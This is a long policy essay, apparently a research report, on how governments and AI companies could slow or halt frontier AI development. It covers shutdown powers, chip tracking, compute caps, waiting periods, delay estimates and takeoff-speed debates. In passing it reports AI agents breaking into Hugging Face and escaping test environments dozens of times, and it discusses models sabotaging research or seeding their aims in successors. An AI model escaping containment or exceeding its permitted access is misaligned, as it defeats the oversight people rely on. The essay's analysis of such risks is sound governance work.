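Control Room works only if OpenAI wants to stop. To stop an unwilling developer, a government would need a law that lets it halt training and internal use, knowledge of where the developer's chips are, and officials who can issue an order within hours.

In 2026, government powers over AI mostly applied to the release of models. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but a model that speeds up research inside an American company may never reach the European market. In the United States, President Trump signed an order asking companies to hand over their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, according to Yellow's *OpenAI Agrees To Let The Government Test Its AI Before Release*. Companies can decline, and a model may have been doing AI research for months before the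 company hands it over.

Courts can order a company to change what it does, but they act slowly. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In November, California sued over at least 80 escapes from test environments, seeking a court order that would require safeguards (reported alongside EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*). The four months between the break-in and the lawsuit are longer than the entire fastest takeoff in the earlier table of doublings, which took about 81 days.

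Chips in large data centres are easy to find, because an owner can't hide a building that uses as much electricity as a city. It is much harder to tell what the chips are doing, because a training run can look from outside like a busy week of customer requests, and one developer may rent chips from several owners. An official with the power to halt a training run would need a list of sites, a contact at each one and a way to check that the run had stopped.

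Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills that Amodei wants Congress to pass: the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security acts. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips after export. This would help officials catch smugglers, but would not show them what chips inside the United States are used for.

Broader proposals were at an early stage. Amodei's essay gives what he calls an early outline of a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the frontier. OpenAI also supports government help with pacing, but its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* contains detailed proposals only for cybersecurity. OpenAI says its proposals on pacing will come "soon".

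Officials could plan emergency procedures without waiting for a new law. They could settle who drafts a shutdown order, how it reaches a data centre's operator at night, which services must keep running, and who guards the model weights during the shutdown. Such plans cost little, and without them even a government with full legal powers could lose several days working out whom to call.

### Stopping everywhere

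A national halt leaves foreign developers free to continue. No world government exists to enforce a rule on every country, and Carlsmith doubts that creating one would be desirable even if it made AI safer.

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools that would let companies and countries slow AI development together. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), argued that society may need "the option to buy time", that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down collectively. It did not call for a pause. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported the letter on 28 July, and the number of signatures has since reached 1,171. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,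 and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan. John Schulman, who also signed, wanted companies to start designing such tools before the government got involved.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it soon, wants countries to build an "off switch" for AI. The *Summary* of its paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes this as the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down unsafe AI projects and verify that nobody is continuing in secret. MIRI wants countries to start now because construction could take years, and argues that they can do so before agreeing whether to halt.

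MIRI expects any halt to come in two stages, a short pause and then a long moratorium on dangerous AI development. Governments might pause after an accident convinces them of the danger, or earlier, since nobody can count on such a warning. One country could pause alone if it were confident that others did not yet pose a threat, and use its pause to press for a global one. The pause would give governments time to negotiate the moratorium, during which people could still use narrow AI systems in medicine and biology.

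A moratorium would need clear rules on what developers may do, a way to verify that they comply, and an agreed response to violations. A draft agreement that MIRI researchers published in November 2025 specifies some of these terms. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the computing power used in a training run, tracks AI chips, checks how they are used, and bans research that leads towards superintelligence or would make cheating easier.

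Verification would start with chips, because developers need huge numbers of them and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory, match them to registered data centres and check how each site uses them. The count would have to be very accurate. If a country has a million chips and inspectors can account for 95%, the missing 50,000 might be enough for a secret training run. MIRI would therefore also restrict the publication of algorithms that reduce the need for chips, and steer key researchers towards safer work, though inspectors would find it much harder to monitor research than to count chips.

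Carlsmith points to several existing models, including the Chemical Weapons Convention and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Countries could build data centres where a rival could destroy them if the agreement broke down, so each side would gain less from cheating. Without an agreement, states might still restrain one another by threatening to sabotage advanced AI projects. MIRI rejects relying on this because it could lead to war and because a country would have to notice a dangerous project in time.

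Little of this existed by the end of 2026. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and Amodei credits the White House with taking steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Either government could use a hotline to warn the other or propose a stop, but not to check whether the other had stopped.

The longer a pause has to last, the more international agreement matters. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States could not pause alone for long enough. He would pause first, partly to show China that the United States was serious, then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without falling behind. Someone who expects a few months of safety work to be enough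 could rely mostly on national powers.

### How the option decays

A pause becomes harder to enforce over time. MIRI calls chip controls very promising because the supply chain is brittle, but warns that they will be much less promising if the supply chain expands before governments act. New factories in more countries would give developers more ways around an agreement, and chips already made stay useful for years.

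Better algorithms weaken chip controls even if nobody builds another factory. Suppose that a dangerous training run now takes 100,000 chips, and that inspectors can reliably find any group of 1,000 or more. The time until a dangerous run becomes too small to find depends on how fast software improves:

| Software efficiency doubles every | Chips needed after one year | After two years | Time until 1,000 chips are enough |
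|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 71,000 | 50,000 | 13 years |
| 6 months | 25,000 | 6,250 | 3 years 4 months |
| 2 months | 1,560 | 24 | 13 months |

The six-month row matches Eth and Davidson's estimate of the current rate, and the two-month row matches the slower end of their guess for full automation of AI research. Chip controls could therefore fail during the takeoff they are meant to stop. The 24-month row shows why an agreement that covers only chips would not last. If restrictions on research slowed software progress to a quarter of its present rate, inspectors would have about ten more years.

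The option to pause can disappear much more suddenly if a company publishes a model's weights or a thief copies them. Nobody can then take back every copy, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model or train it further. A pause could still prevent stronger models, but it could never again stop the use of that one. If the model could do AI research, a pause would also start to become less effective at preventing stronger models.

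Economic dependence also makes AI harder to stop, but more slowly. Suppose that switching off AI services would cost a country 0.2% of its output this year, that this share triples every year, and that the government would accept a loss of up to 1%. It could order a shutdown this year or next, when the loss would be 0.6%, but not the year after, when it would be 1.8%. The government can avoid much of this loss by stopping training and automated research while people keep using existing models. That requires separate controls for research and customer services, which OpenAI has.

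Carlsmith expects that political willingness to restrain AI could rise dramatically once the technology starts to transform the world. By then, governments could have much less ability to stop its development. This is a strong reason to build the tools for a halt that take a long time, such as chip tracking, while few people think a halt is necessary.

### Objections to building the brakes

The most serious objection is that whoever can stop all AI development can also decide who may continue. Carlsmith worries that many international schemes would concentrate power and centralise development, especially if they let approved groups keep doing safety research and later resume building. An authority that could only prohibit development would be simpler, but it would also block much of the research the pause is meant to make time for.

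MIRI replies that any safe route to advanced AI probably leaves fewer parties in control. It thinks the danger of authoritarian rule is greatest if one country gains a decisive lead and then imposes a halt, and relatively low if many countries build the off switch together. This is a good argument against waiting for one country to pull ahead, but it does less to reassure people who fear that governments would use their joint control against their own citizens, or that large companies would help write the rules. 罗 points out that the loudest calls to slow down come from the leading companies, and argues that the rules must treat everyone alike.

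A president could also use emergency powers for other ends, such as halting a company that had refused to work with the armed forces and citing safety as the reason. Legislators can make this harder by letting officials stop a run but not seize the model or redirect the chips, and by having each order lapse after two weeks unless a court confirms it. The drawbacks are that the court would need to understand secret technical evidence quickly, and a developer could use the hearing to delay.

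Other objections concern the pause itself. A pause might never end if officials took the blame for every accident after a restart but none for cures that arrived late. Progress might also build up during the pause and arrive all at once afterwards, which people in the field call an overhang. Suppose the computing power in the largest training run would normally triple each year, and factories keep making chips during a two-year halt. The first run afterwards could be nine times as large as the last one before it, and society would have had no experience with anything in between. Carlsmith worries about overhangs, and also about the risk that a badly timed pause causes a backlash without making anyone safer.

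Amodei's main objection to a full stop is that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He doesn't think this rules out going more slowly. Mowshowitz reports and shares Amodei's view that the United States has other ways to slow China down and a large enough advantage to allow reasonable precautions. A long pause would use up that advantage, so the argument supports delays of months but is weaker for longer ones. A verified agreement would meet the objection more fully, but only if verification worked.

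None of these objections to halting AI development is a reason to lack the ability to halt it. But having that ability makes a halt easier and therefore more likely, so someone who is sure that a halt would be a mistake has some reason to oppose creating the ability. For everyone less certain, the better course is to create it with limits on who can order a halt and how long it can last.

### Rehearsals and restarts

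To halt a system, someone has to notice the problem, someone then has to decide to stop, the order has to reach the right machines, and the machines have to stop. If each of these four steps works 90% of the time, all four work only 66% of the time, roughly the two-in-three chance that cut the indicator's value by more than half. If practice raises each step's reliability to 98%, all four work 92% of the time.

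OpenAI already has teams of its models try to escape their test environments, according to EconoTimes. This tests containment, but not the company's ability to stop a job. To test that, a company could halt a real job at night or during a holiday, without warning the staff on duty, and record how long each step took. It could also switch off Control Room on purpose to check whether every job loses permission. One of OpenAI's monitoring systems did not cover September's training environment, a gap that a drill could have exposed earlier. Drills also show planners how long a response takes, which helps them set a tripwire far enough ahead of the danger.

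Governments can rehearse too, though mostly with simulated orders. Officials could ask the operator of every large data centre to show, without cutting anyone off, which switches it would use. American and Chinese inspectors could practise counting chips at a few sites in each other's countries long before either side accepted a limit, so that they would discover a failed count while it was still harmless.

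Everyone involved should also know what would end the pause. If the condition is "when it is safe", the people who want to restart and the people who don't can't settle whether it has been met. OpenAI's September conditions were better, because staff could check whether a fix worked and whether new attacks failed. Anthropic gave a date, with a longer delay if its security and alignment still fell short, but outsiders don't know what level it has to reach. MIRI's moratorium would last until people understood AI well enough to solve its safety problems with confidence, which nobody has a way to test.

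In the earlier cost example, a planner should pause if the probability of a fast takeoff is above 25%, which suggests using the same threshold to decide when to resume. If a warning has raised the probability to 77%, the planner should resume when new evidence brings it back below 25%. If no study planned for the next few months could lower the probability that far, the planner has to choose between a much longer pause and a different safeguard.

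Developers can also restart in steps, which addresses much of the overhang problem. After the two-year halt described above, they could first train a model three times as large as the last one before the halt, test it for several months, and only then train one nine times as large as that pre-halt model. OpenAI did something similar in August, when it resumed smaller training runs and used them to check its safeguards while the largest run stayed on hold.

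## Choosing how to slow down and estimating what it buys

Most tripwires should trigger something milder than a full halt, because nobody can time a pause well without knowing the takeoff speed. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* adds that pausing too early keeps people from learning how close the danger is. It favors measures that planners can tighten or loosen, such as a cap that rises at a rate they can change.

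### What each response restricts

A waiting period bars a company from using a new model for AI research for some time after training it. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for models with significantly greater capabilities, and would let a government agency extend it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. During those days, it won't use the new model for research that improves the capabilities of later models, but may use it for safety research.

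Research continues with the previous model, so the effect depends on how far behind that model is. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every four months, a model 14 days behind handles tasks about 8% shorter than the newest model can. The tasks are 29% shorter for a model 60 days behind and 79% shorter for one nine months behind.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) tentatively suggests a lag of nine months. Under a lag, the models that companies may use for AI research keep improving, whereas a freeze bars them from using any model above a capability level that regulators choose. Both measures also delay when a model becomes capable enough to sabotage the research it does, or to train its successor to share its aims.

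A compute cap limits the share of a company's computing power that goes to capability research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) describe a company that spends 64% of its compute on capability research, 19% on customers and 4% on other research, such as safety. At a slower pace, it might spend 19% on capability research, 51% on customers and 11% on other research. A cap slows both experiments and the AI systems that do research, because both run on the same chips. The company can still sell what the remaining chips produce.

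A cap set at a fixed percentage of a company's chips gets weaker as the company grows. If the number of chips doubles every six months, 15% of them after a year equals 60% of the original stock, almost as much as the 64% the company used for capability research before the cap. Regulators who want to hold research compute steady would have to keep lowering the percentage.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues also describe a version with minimum shares, such as 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for everything else. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results of its safety research. Auditors would less often need to judge whether a project is really about safety, since few companies would want to give their competitors a valuable capability advance.

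Delaying a training run postpones one large model but lets the rest of the research continue. A full halt stops all improvement in frontier capabilities, including in models that only the company uses. Lifland and colleagues note that a government could enforce a halt simply by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers. They see it as a stopgap until regulators have a measure that lets training resume.

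### Checking compliance

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project argues that nearly all of these measures depend on knowing how a company uses its chips. Even waiting periods do, because a company could run the restricted model on chips the auditors don't know about. The paper proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute and that outside auditors verify these reports.

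To produce the report, a company would log every job with its user, chip type, running time and purpose, then convert time on different chips into a common unit. AI systems and people would classify the jobs. Any work that advanced capabilities would count as capability research, even if it also helped safety. Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), the full version of the proposal, suggests a public disclosure every two weeks. Each would include an estimated error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had not counted as capability research. Companies could first add the disclosures to the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later move them into financial reports, where false statements carry greater liability.

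Dean and Larsen don't think basic logging is robust enough to verify a real slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%. If this means six percentage points of all compute, a company under a 15% cap might be using 21%, or 40% more than the rule allows. Under a 5% cap, the same error would let it use more than twice its limit, so a stricter cap needs more accurate auditing.

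The measures differ in how companies could get round them and in what happens when they end:

| Response | What auditors must confirm | How a company could evade it | What happens when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | No AI research job uses the new model | Get research help from its own public service or a rival's model; improve models in steps too small to count | Researchers switch to a slightly better model |
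| Model freeze | No AI research job uses a model above the limit | The same ways, with more to gain | Researchers switch to a much better model if the freeze was long |
| Compute cap | Where all the chips are and what each job is for | Call capability research safety research, or use outside chips | Research compute jumps unless the cap rises in steps |
| Delayed training run | No chips anywhere are running the training job | Train in secret, or keep improving an existing model | The next run uses all the software improvements made in the meantime |
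| Full halt | No chips anywhere are improving frontier models | Use hidden chips | Training resumes with more chips than before |

Delaying a run therefore creates an overhang of unused software improvements, which Lifland points out a rival could steal before the run starts. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions for a burst of progress after a limit on training compute. First, the limit must end suddenly or be evaded. Second, progress must be able to catch up with where it would have been without the limit. A compute cap leaves less room for catching up than a delayed run does, because it slows the research itself and so leaves fewer unused ideas.

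But a cap, like a halt, should still end in steps. If a regulator raised it from 15% to 64% all at once, research compute would become 4.3 times as large.

Regulators also have to decide whether a limit should depend on evidence. An unconditional limit, such as a 10% cap throughout the takeoff, doesn't require anyone to agree that a model is dangerous. A conditional limit is an if-then commitment, so it holds back progress only once a tripwire is crossed, but it brings back the disputes over tests and thresholds. The AI Futures Project currently prefers compute caps to rules that block a model until its developer proves it safe. A planner could combine the two by starting with a loose cap and tightening it if a tripwire is crossed.

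### How much delay each response buys

The AI Futures Project used its model of AI takeoff to estimate the effect of Anthropic's recent measures and of Amodei's proposal. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same model for superintelligence (ASI):

| Response | What comes later | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
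| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
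| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% compute cap from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

The six-week delay achieves so little because it happens once and the other research goes on. The postponed run also makes up some of the lost time. Suppose the company's chips and the efficiency of its software both double every six months. After six weeks, a day of training achieves about 1.4 times as much as before, so a run that would have taken 90 days takes 65. The finished model arrives 17 days late instead of 42. Lifland's estimate of the delay is much lower, though he thinks his model slightly understates it.

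A waiting period applies to every new model, so the delays accumulate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once AI begins to improve itself. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days if research stopped during each one. Gould and Bostock's figure is less than half of that because researchers keep working with the best model already in use. The delay is longer for later milestones, probably because AI does more of the research by then and each wait slows work on the next model.

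In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to improve alignment. Gould and Bostock estimate that the 60-day version of his waiting period would gain four months, less than he had hoped for. Häggström compares Anthropic's 14-day promise to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

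The compute cap buys more because it takes away most of the chips that research uses, rather than replacing a new research model with a slightly older one. How much this slows research is uncertain. Gan's model of a frontier laboratory assumes that

pace of capability research ∝ (share of compute × total compute)^ε,

where ε measures how strongly the pace depends on compute. With an ε of 0.5, a company that halves its research share works at 71% of its old pace. The table applies this formula to a cut from 64% to 15% at the start of a takeoff that would otherwise last 18 months:

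| ε | Pace just after the cut | Delay if the number of chips stays the same | Delay if it doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 65% of the old pace | 10 months | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 48% | 19 months | 9 months |
| 0.7 | 36% | 32 months | 11 months |

Larsen and Dean's figure of about a year is close to the top of the last column. Chip growth matters as much as ε here, so a regulator who could also slow purchases of new chips would gain far more time from the same cap.

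*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives another reason to expect more from caps than from waiting periods. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments, and that counting this extra compute separately brings AI's share below half. In the formula he uses, the rate of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling both doubles the rate, but doubling labour alone multiplies it by only 1.46. A waiting period affects the labour that AI provides but not the extra compute.

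All of these delay estimates are imprecise. Lifland's figures for waiting periods are medians of wide distributions. They also rest on the generous assumption that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, whereas Amodei's wording covers only significantly more capable models. Gould and Bostock's results agree fairly well with Lifland's, but both come from the same model, so the agreement doesn't confirm the model's assumptions. Larsen and Dean call their figure rough and say they are not very confident in any detail of their proposal.

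A cap is useful when the takeoff speed is unknown because it should work in a slow takeoff too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models a world in which software improvements alone can't cause an explosion. In that world, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons. The five doublings from a 16-hour horizon to about three months of work would then take 40 months instead of 20. A waiting period would matter less in that world because AI would be doing less to speed up its own development.

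*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), a post from the AI Futures Project, finds that caps work about as well as lags and freezes, or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, while a lag or a freeze has more long-term benefits, so the best policy would combine them. If one is much easier to pass into law, the post recommends pushing for that one.

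### What safety research could do with the time

A delay reduces risk only if something useful happens during it. Gan models a company that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers during an 18-month takeoff. At full speed the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%, and the chance of permanently losing control of AI is 75%.

The danger comes in two forms. State risk builds up with every month that a capable model exists, and step risk comes with each advance in capability. Safety research produces knowledge, S, that reduces both:

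monthly hazard = (state risk + step risk × pace of progress) × e^(−S).

Slowing down gives safety knowledge more time to grow before stronger models arrive. It doesn't reduce step risk by itself, because the company still takes the same steps later. It also adds months of state risk.

In Gan's model, the company can move compute from customers to safety research, as long as customers lose no more than the equivalent of about 2.1 months of normal service over the takeoff. Keeping safety's share of compute at a constant 14.8% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Starting with more than a third of compute in safety and reducing the share to 5% by the halfway point lowers it to 51%. Early safety research helps more because its results protect against all the later danger. Customers also lose less service when the research is done early, because the company has fewer chips and weaker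 models to offer them then.

Gan also starts from a catastrophe risk of 25%, which the same policy reduces to 14%. The policy cuts the total hazard by about half in both cases, although the risk falls by different amounts. If H is the hazard added up over the whole takeoff, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). The policy reduces H from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first case and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second.

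This reduction involves no delay, since capability research keeps its 50%. Slowing it becomes worthwhile when society will accept a larger loss of services:

| Services customers give up | Catastrophe risk if only customers lose compute | Risk if the company may also cut capability research | Longest delay to any capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | None |
| 2.1 months' worth | 51% | 51% | Almost none |
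| 6.2 months' worth | 36% | 34% | 1 month |
| 12.4 months' worth | 30% | 21% | 2.8 months |

The table assumes that customers can use all the chips that capability research releases at the end of the takeoff, so finishing early is valuable to them, which counts against slowing research. If customers couldn't use those chips, slowing research would be worthwhile even at the smallest loss of services. Slowing research is also more attractive when research already takes a large share of the compute. Gan's tipping point is 64%, and Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users, so research's share could still be below 64%, but it suggests that Anthropic should take some of the compute for safety from capability research.

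All these percentages depend on how productive safety research is, which no one has measured. Gan takes the 75% risk from an example by the AI Futures Project and sets the productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk to 40%. With that setting, a year of ordinary safety research reduces all later hazard to 36% of what it would have been. If safety research were a tenth as productive, a year of it would reduce later hazard only to 90%. Below about a sixth of the assumed productivity, slowing capability research without adding to safety research raises the risk in the model, because the longer exposure adds more risk than the researchers' findings remove.

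Amodei gives a reason to think safety research has become more productive. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of stronger ones. Models now misbehave in relevant ways, which gives researchers real examples to study. His argument is plausible, but it doesn't show that a year of research would remove nearly two thirds of the danger.

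Other assumptions in the model also favour safety research: auditors can enforce every allocation, knowledge gained from weak AI models works equally well on strong ones, and the danger ends once AI surpasses the top human experts. The model includes only one company and uses a 12-month limit on delays in place of a rival.

### Whether the United States can afford a delay

American companies might lose their lead by slowing down. Amodei wants democracies to coordinate their pacing, keep their export controls on chips and seek an agreement with China. He expects that this can give them time for safety without giving up the lead. Anthropic has likewise argued that democracies have a substantial advantage in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it.

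In a Forethought analysis, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that this advantage matters more than being a few months ahead in research. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Because research is hard to divide among more chips and AI workers, Parrack estimates that the American lab does research only about 1.9 times as fast when the two labs' models are equally capable. It could therefore match the Chinese lab's speed with less than a third of its research compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies.

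Parrack's figures can be used to estimate the effect of the 15% cap. If both laboratories now spend 64% of their compute on capability research, the cap would leave the American laboratory with 82% as much research compute as the Chinese one. By the same relationship between compute and speed, its research would be about 10% slower. Over a year it would lose a little more than a month of its estimated four- to eight-month lead. The United States could therefore probably keep this cap for a year without losing its lead, though not indefinitely.

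Parrack considers several ways the argument could fail. China could pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. If two equal Chinese laboratories merged their chips, the American laboratory's compute advantage would fall from 3.5 times to 1.75 times, and its speed advantage from 1.9 times to about 1.3 times. Export controls could also fail, in which case a longer slowdown would give China more time to catch up in chips.

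On the other hand, going at full speed also brings setbacks. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks or months in 2026, so a steadier pace might lose little time overall. The present American lead is also insecure, because China could erase much of it at once by stealing model weights or research secrets. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues add that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, since they would have weaker American models to learn from and less worth stealing. This holds only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on American work.

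The AI Futures Project agrees that the United States can start alone, but thinks a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover. Larsen and Dean would use the year to put a more durable policy in place, such as an international agreement. However, TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reported in September that China had called the idea a "Cold War tactic". Verified disclosures might ease that suspicion by letting Chinese officials see that American companies had really moved their chips away from capability research.

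Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, focuses more on American politics. He thinks that once rapid progress or further accidents alarm Congress or the president, competition with China will no longer be enough to keep them from restricting AI. If nobody has prepared a workable way to do so by then, they may shut down one or two laboratories, ban new models or outlaw recursive self-improvement. He considers a full pause a blunder because the country would have to resume later from a worse position.

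Leicht also doubts that compute caps are enough on their own, because he thinks companies could game them fairly easily. He would prepare three kinds of pacing and use them in sequence: limits on resources such as compute, safety standards that a developer must meet before going further, and limits on how much progress a company may make in a given time. A limit on progress would still constrain a company that found a way to do more with its permitted chips, but regulators would need a measure of progress that companies can't easily manipulate. Leicht thinks even people who want AI to advance quickly have reason to support this work, because a moderate speed limit could spare the industry a much harsher crackdown.

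## When the warning comes too late

The most serious objection to an adaptive plan is that its warning may not leave enough time to act. This could happen in four ways. Capabilities may jump without any earlier sign. A sign may exist that only a few people inside a company can see, or that no existing test detects. People may see the sign but disagree about what it means. Or they may agree but respond more slowly than the danger develops.

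These failures need different remedies. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes risk evaluation, the ability to track and forecast how dangerous AI development is, from capability restraint, the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. Better risk evaluation helps when a warning sign is hidden or disputed, but it does little about a slow response and doesn't help if there is no sign to evaluate.

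### The fire-alarm argument

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, builds on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors pretending not to care. Of eight groups of three real students, five did nothing even when the smoke made them cough. Yudkowsky argues that nobody wanted to look frightened of something harmless, so everyone stayed calm and took everyone else's calm as reassurance.

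A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it gets people to leave because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for going. Yudkowsky argues that AI will never have such an alarm, because any sign is "always going to be arguable". Sceptics often have a good reason to discount the latest impressive result, since the hard-looking tasks that AI masters first tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had overrated. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, researchers learned mainly that a machine could play superb chess without much general intelligence.

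Experts can also be very close to a breakthrough without knowing it. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he produced one. Yudkowsky once questioned a panel of leading AI researchers, most of whom thought human-level AI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two gave tentative answers. Within months AI had made a surprising advance on one of the two tasks, though it had not passed the threshold the researcher named.

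One reader of the essay compares the situation to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, the expected wait is another twenty rolls. Nothing changes between rolls, so there is no warning that a 1 is coming. AI researchers are in a better position if they can measure progress towards a breakthrough.

### The case for a gradual takeoff

Christiano argued in 2018 that there will be a lot of progress to measure. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes his case, someone who can build an astonishing machine could probably have built a slightly worse one a little earlier, and that one would already change the world. AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that is great at it.

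Yudkowsky's main counterexample is human evolution. Chimpanzees and humans have broadly similar brains, but only humans built nuclear reactors. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or engineering, so a small change could produce abilities that had never mattered before. AI companies do select for usefulness, so if a simple change would make their product ten times better, they would probably have made it already.

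This reply is good when companies know what to look for, but weaker when progress depends on an idea nobody has had. Progress can also be smooth on one measure and abrupt on the measures people care about. The essay gives the example of an AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 leads only to a minor paper, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society.

Even a slow takeoff might give little warning in economic data. In a comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano considers AI that can fully replace human work and triples its output every year. World output first doubles within one year when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output. It also doubled over the previous four years, so this counts as a slow takeoff by his definition. Yet AI produced only 11% as much as people did two years before that one-year doubling began, and about 1% four years before. Anyone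 who waited for AI to dominate the growth statistics would have very little time left.

In the same comment, Christiano raised his estimate for a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, with most of that probability on cases close to the boundary between slow and fast. He gave less than 10% to sudden leaps, called "teleportation" in the discussion. By his figures, no more than about a quarter of fast takeoffs would come without intermediate stages.

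### Jumps in earlier technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) looks for jumps in 38 technological trends and measures each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. For example, if a record has been rising by two units a year and then rises by 200 units in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the new record is 95 years early.

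| Size of jump | Jumps found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 years early | 88 | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| At least 100 years early | 39 | 15 of 38 (39%) |
| At least 100 years early and clearly outside the earlier trend | 14 | 12 of 38 (32%) |

The 88 jumps came from 63 events, because one invention can break several records. Ten events produced the 14 jumps in the last row. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the 32% is roughly an upper limit for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* made a separate count and found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%. Its author supposes that a third of those would pass a stricter test, which would lower the figure to 8%.

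The ten events differ in how much warning they gave. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) notes that explosives took about a thousand years to improve from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT, and no series of slightly weaker bombs came before them as a warning.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was also a jump, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but their speed didn't count towards the Atlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles. Years of improvement then counted all at once. Grace makes a similar point about the intercontinental missile, which in 1957 cut the time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. A ballistic missile has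 to be extremely fast to travel that far, so someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted the jump.

AI capabilities could jump in the same way. An AI system that does nine tenths of a research project well may still need a person throughout, and the last improvement could suddenly remove that need. Planners would see this coming only if they tracked separate abilities, such as reliability on long tasks, as well as finished projects.

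In AI, the study found no jump of more than ten years in chess programs between 1984 and 2018. It also found none when AlexNet, a neural network, won an image-recognition contest in 2012, but there were only two years of earlier results to compare it with. Yudkowsky prefers the example of AlphaGo, which was far better than earlier Go programs.

Ten years is also too coarse a standard for AI today. METR's time horizon has recently doubled about every four months, so a jump of only two years of progress at that rate would multiply it by 64, from 16 hours of work to about six months. Such a jump would be too small to count in the historical study, but it could cross all of a planner's tripwires at once.

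### The signs so far

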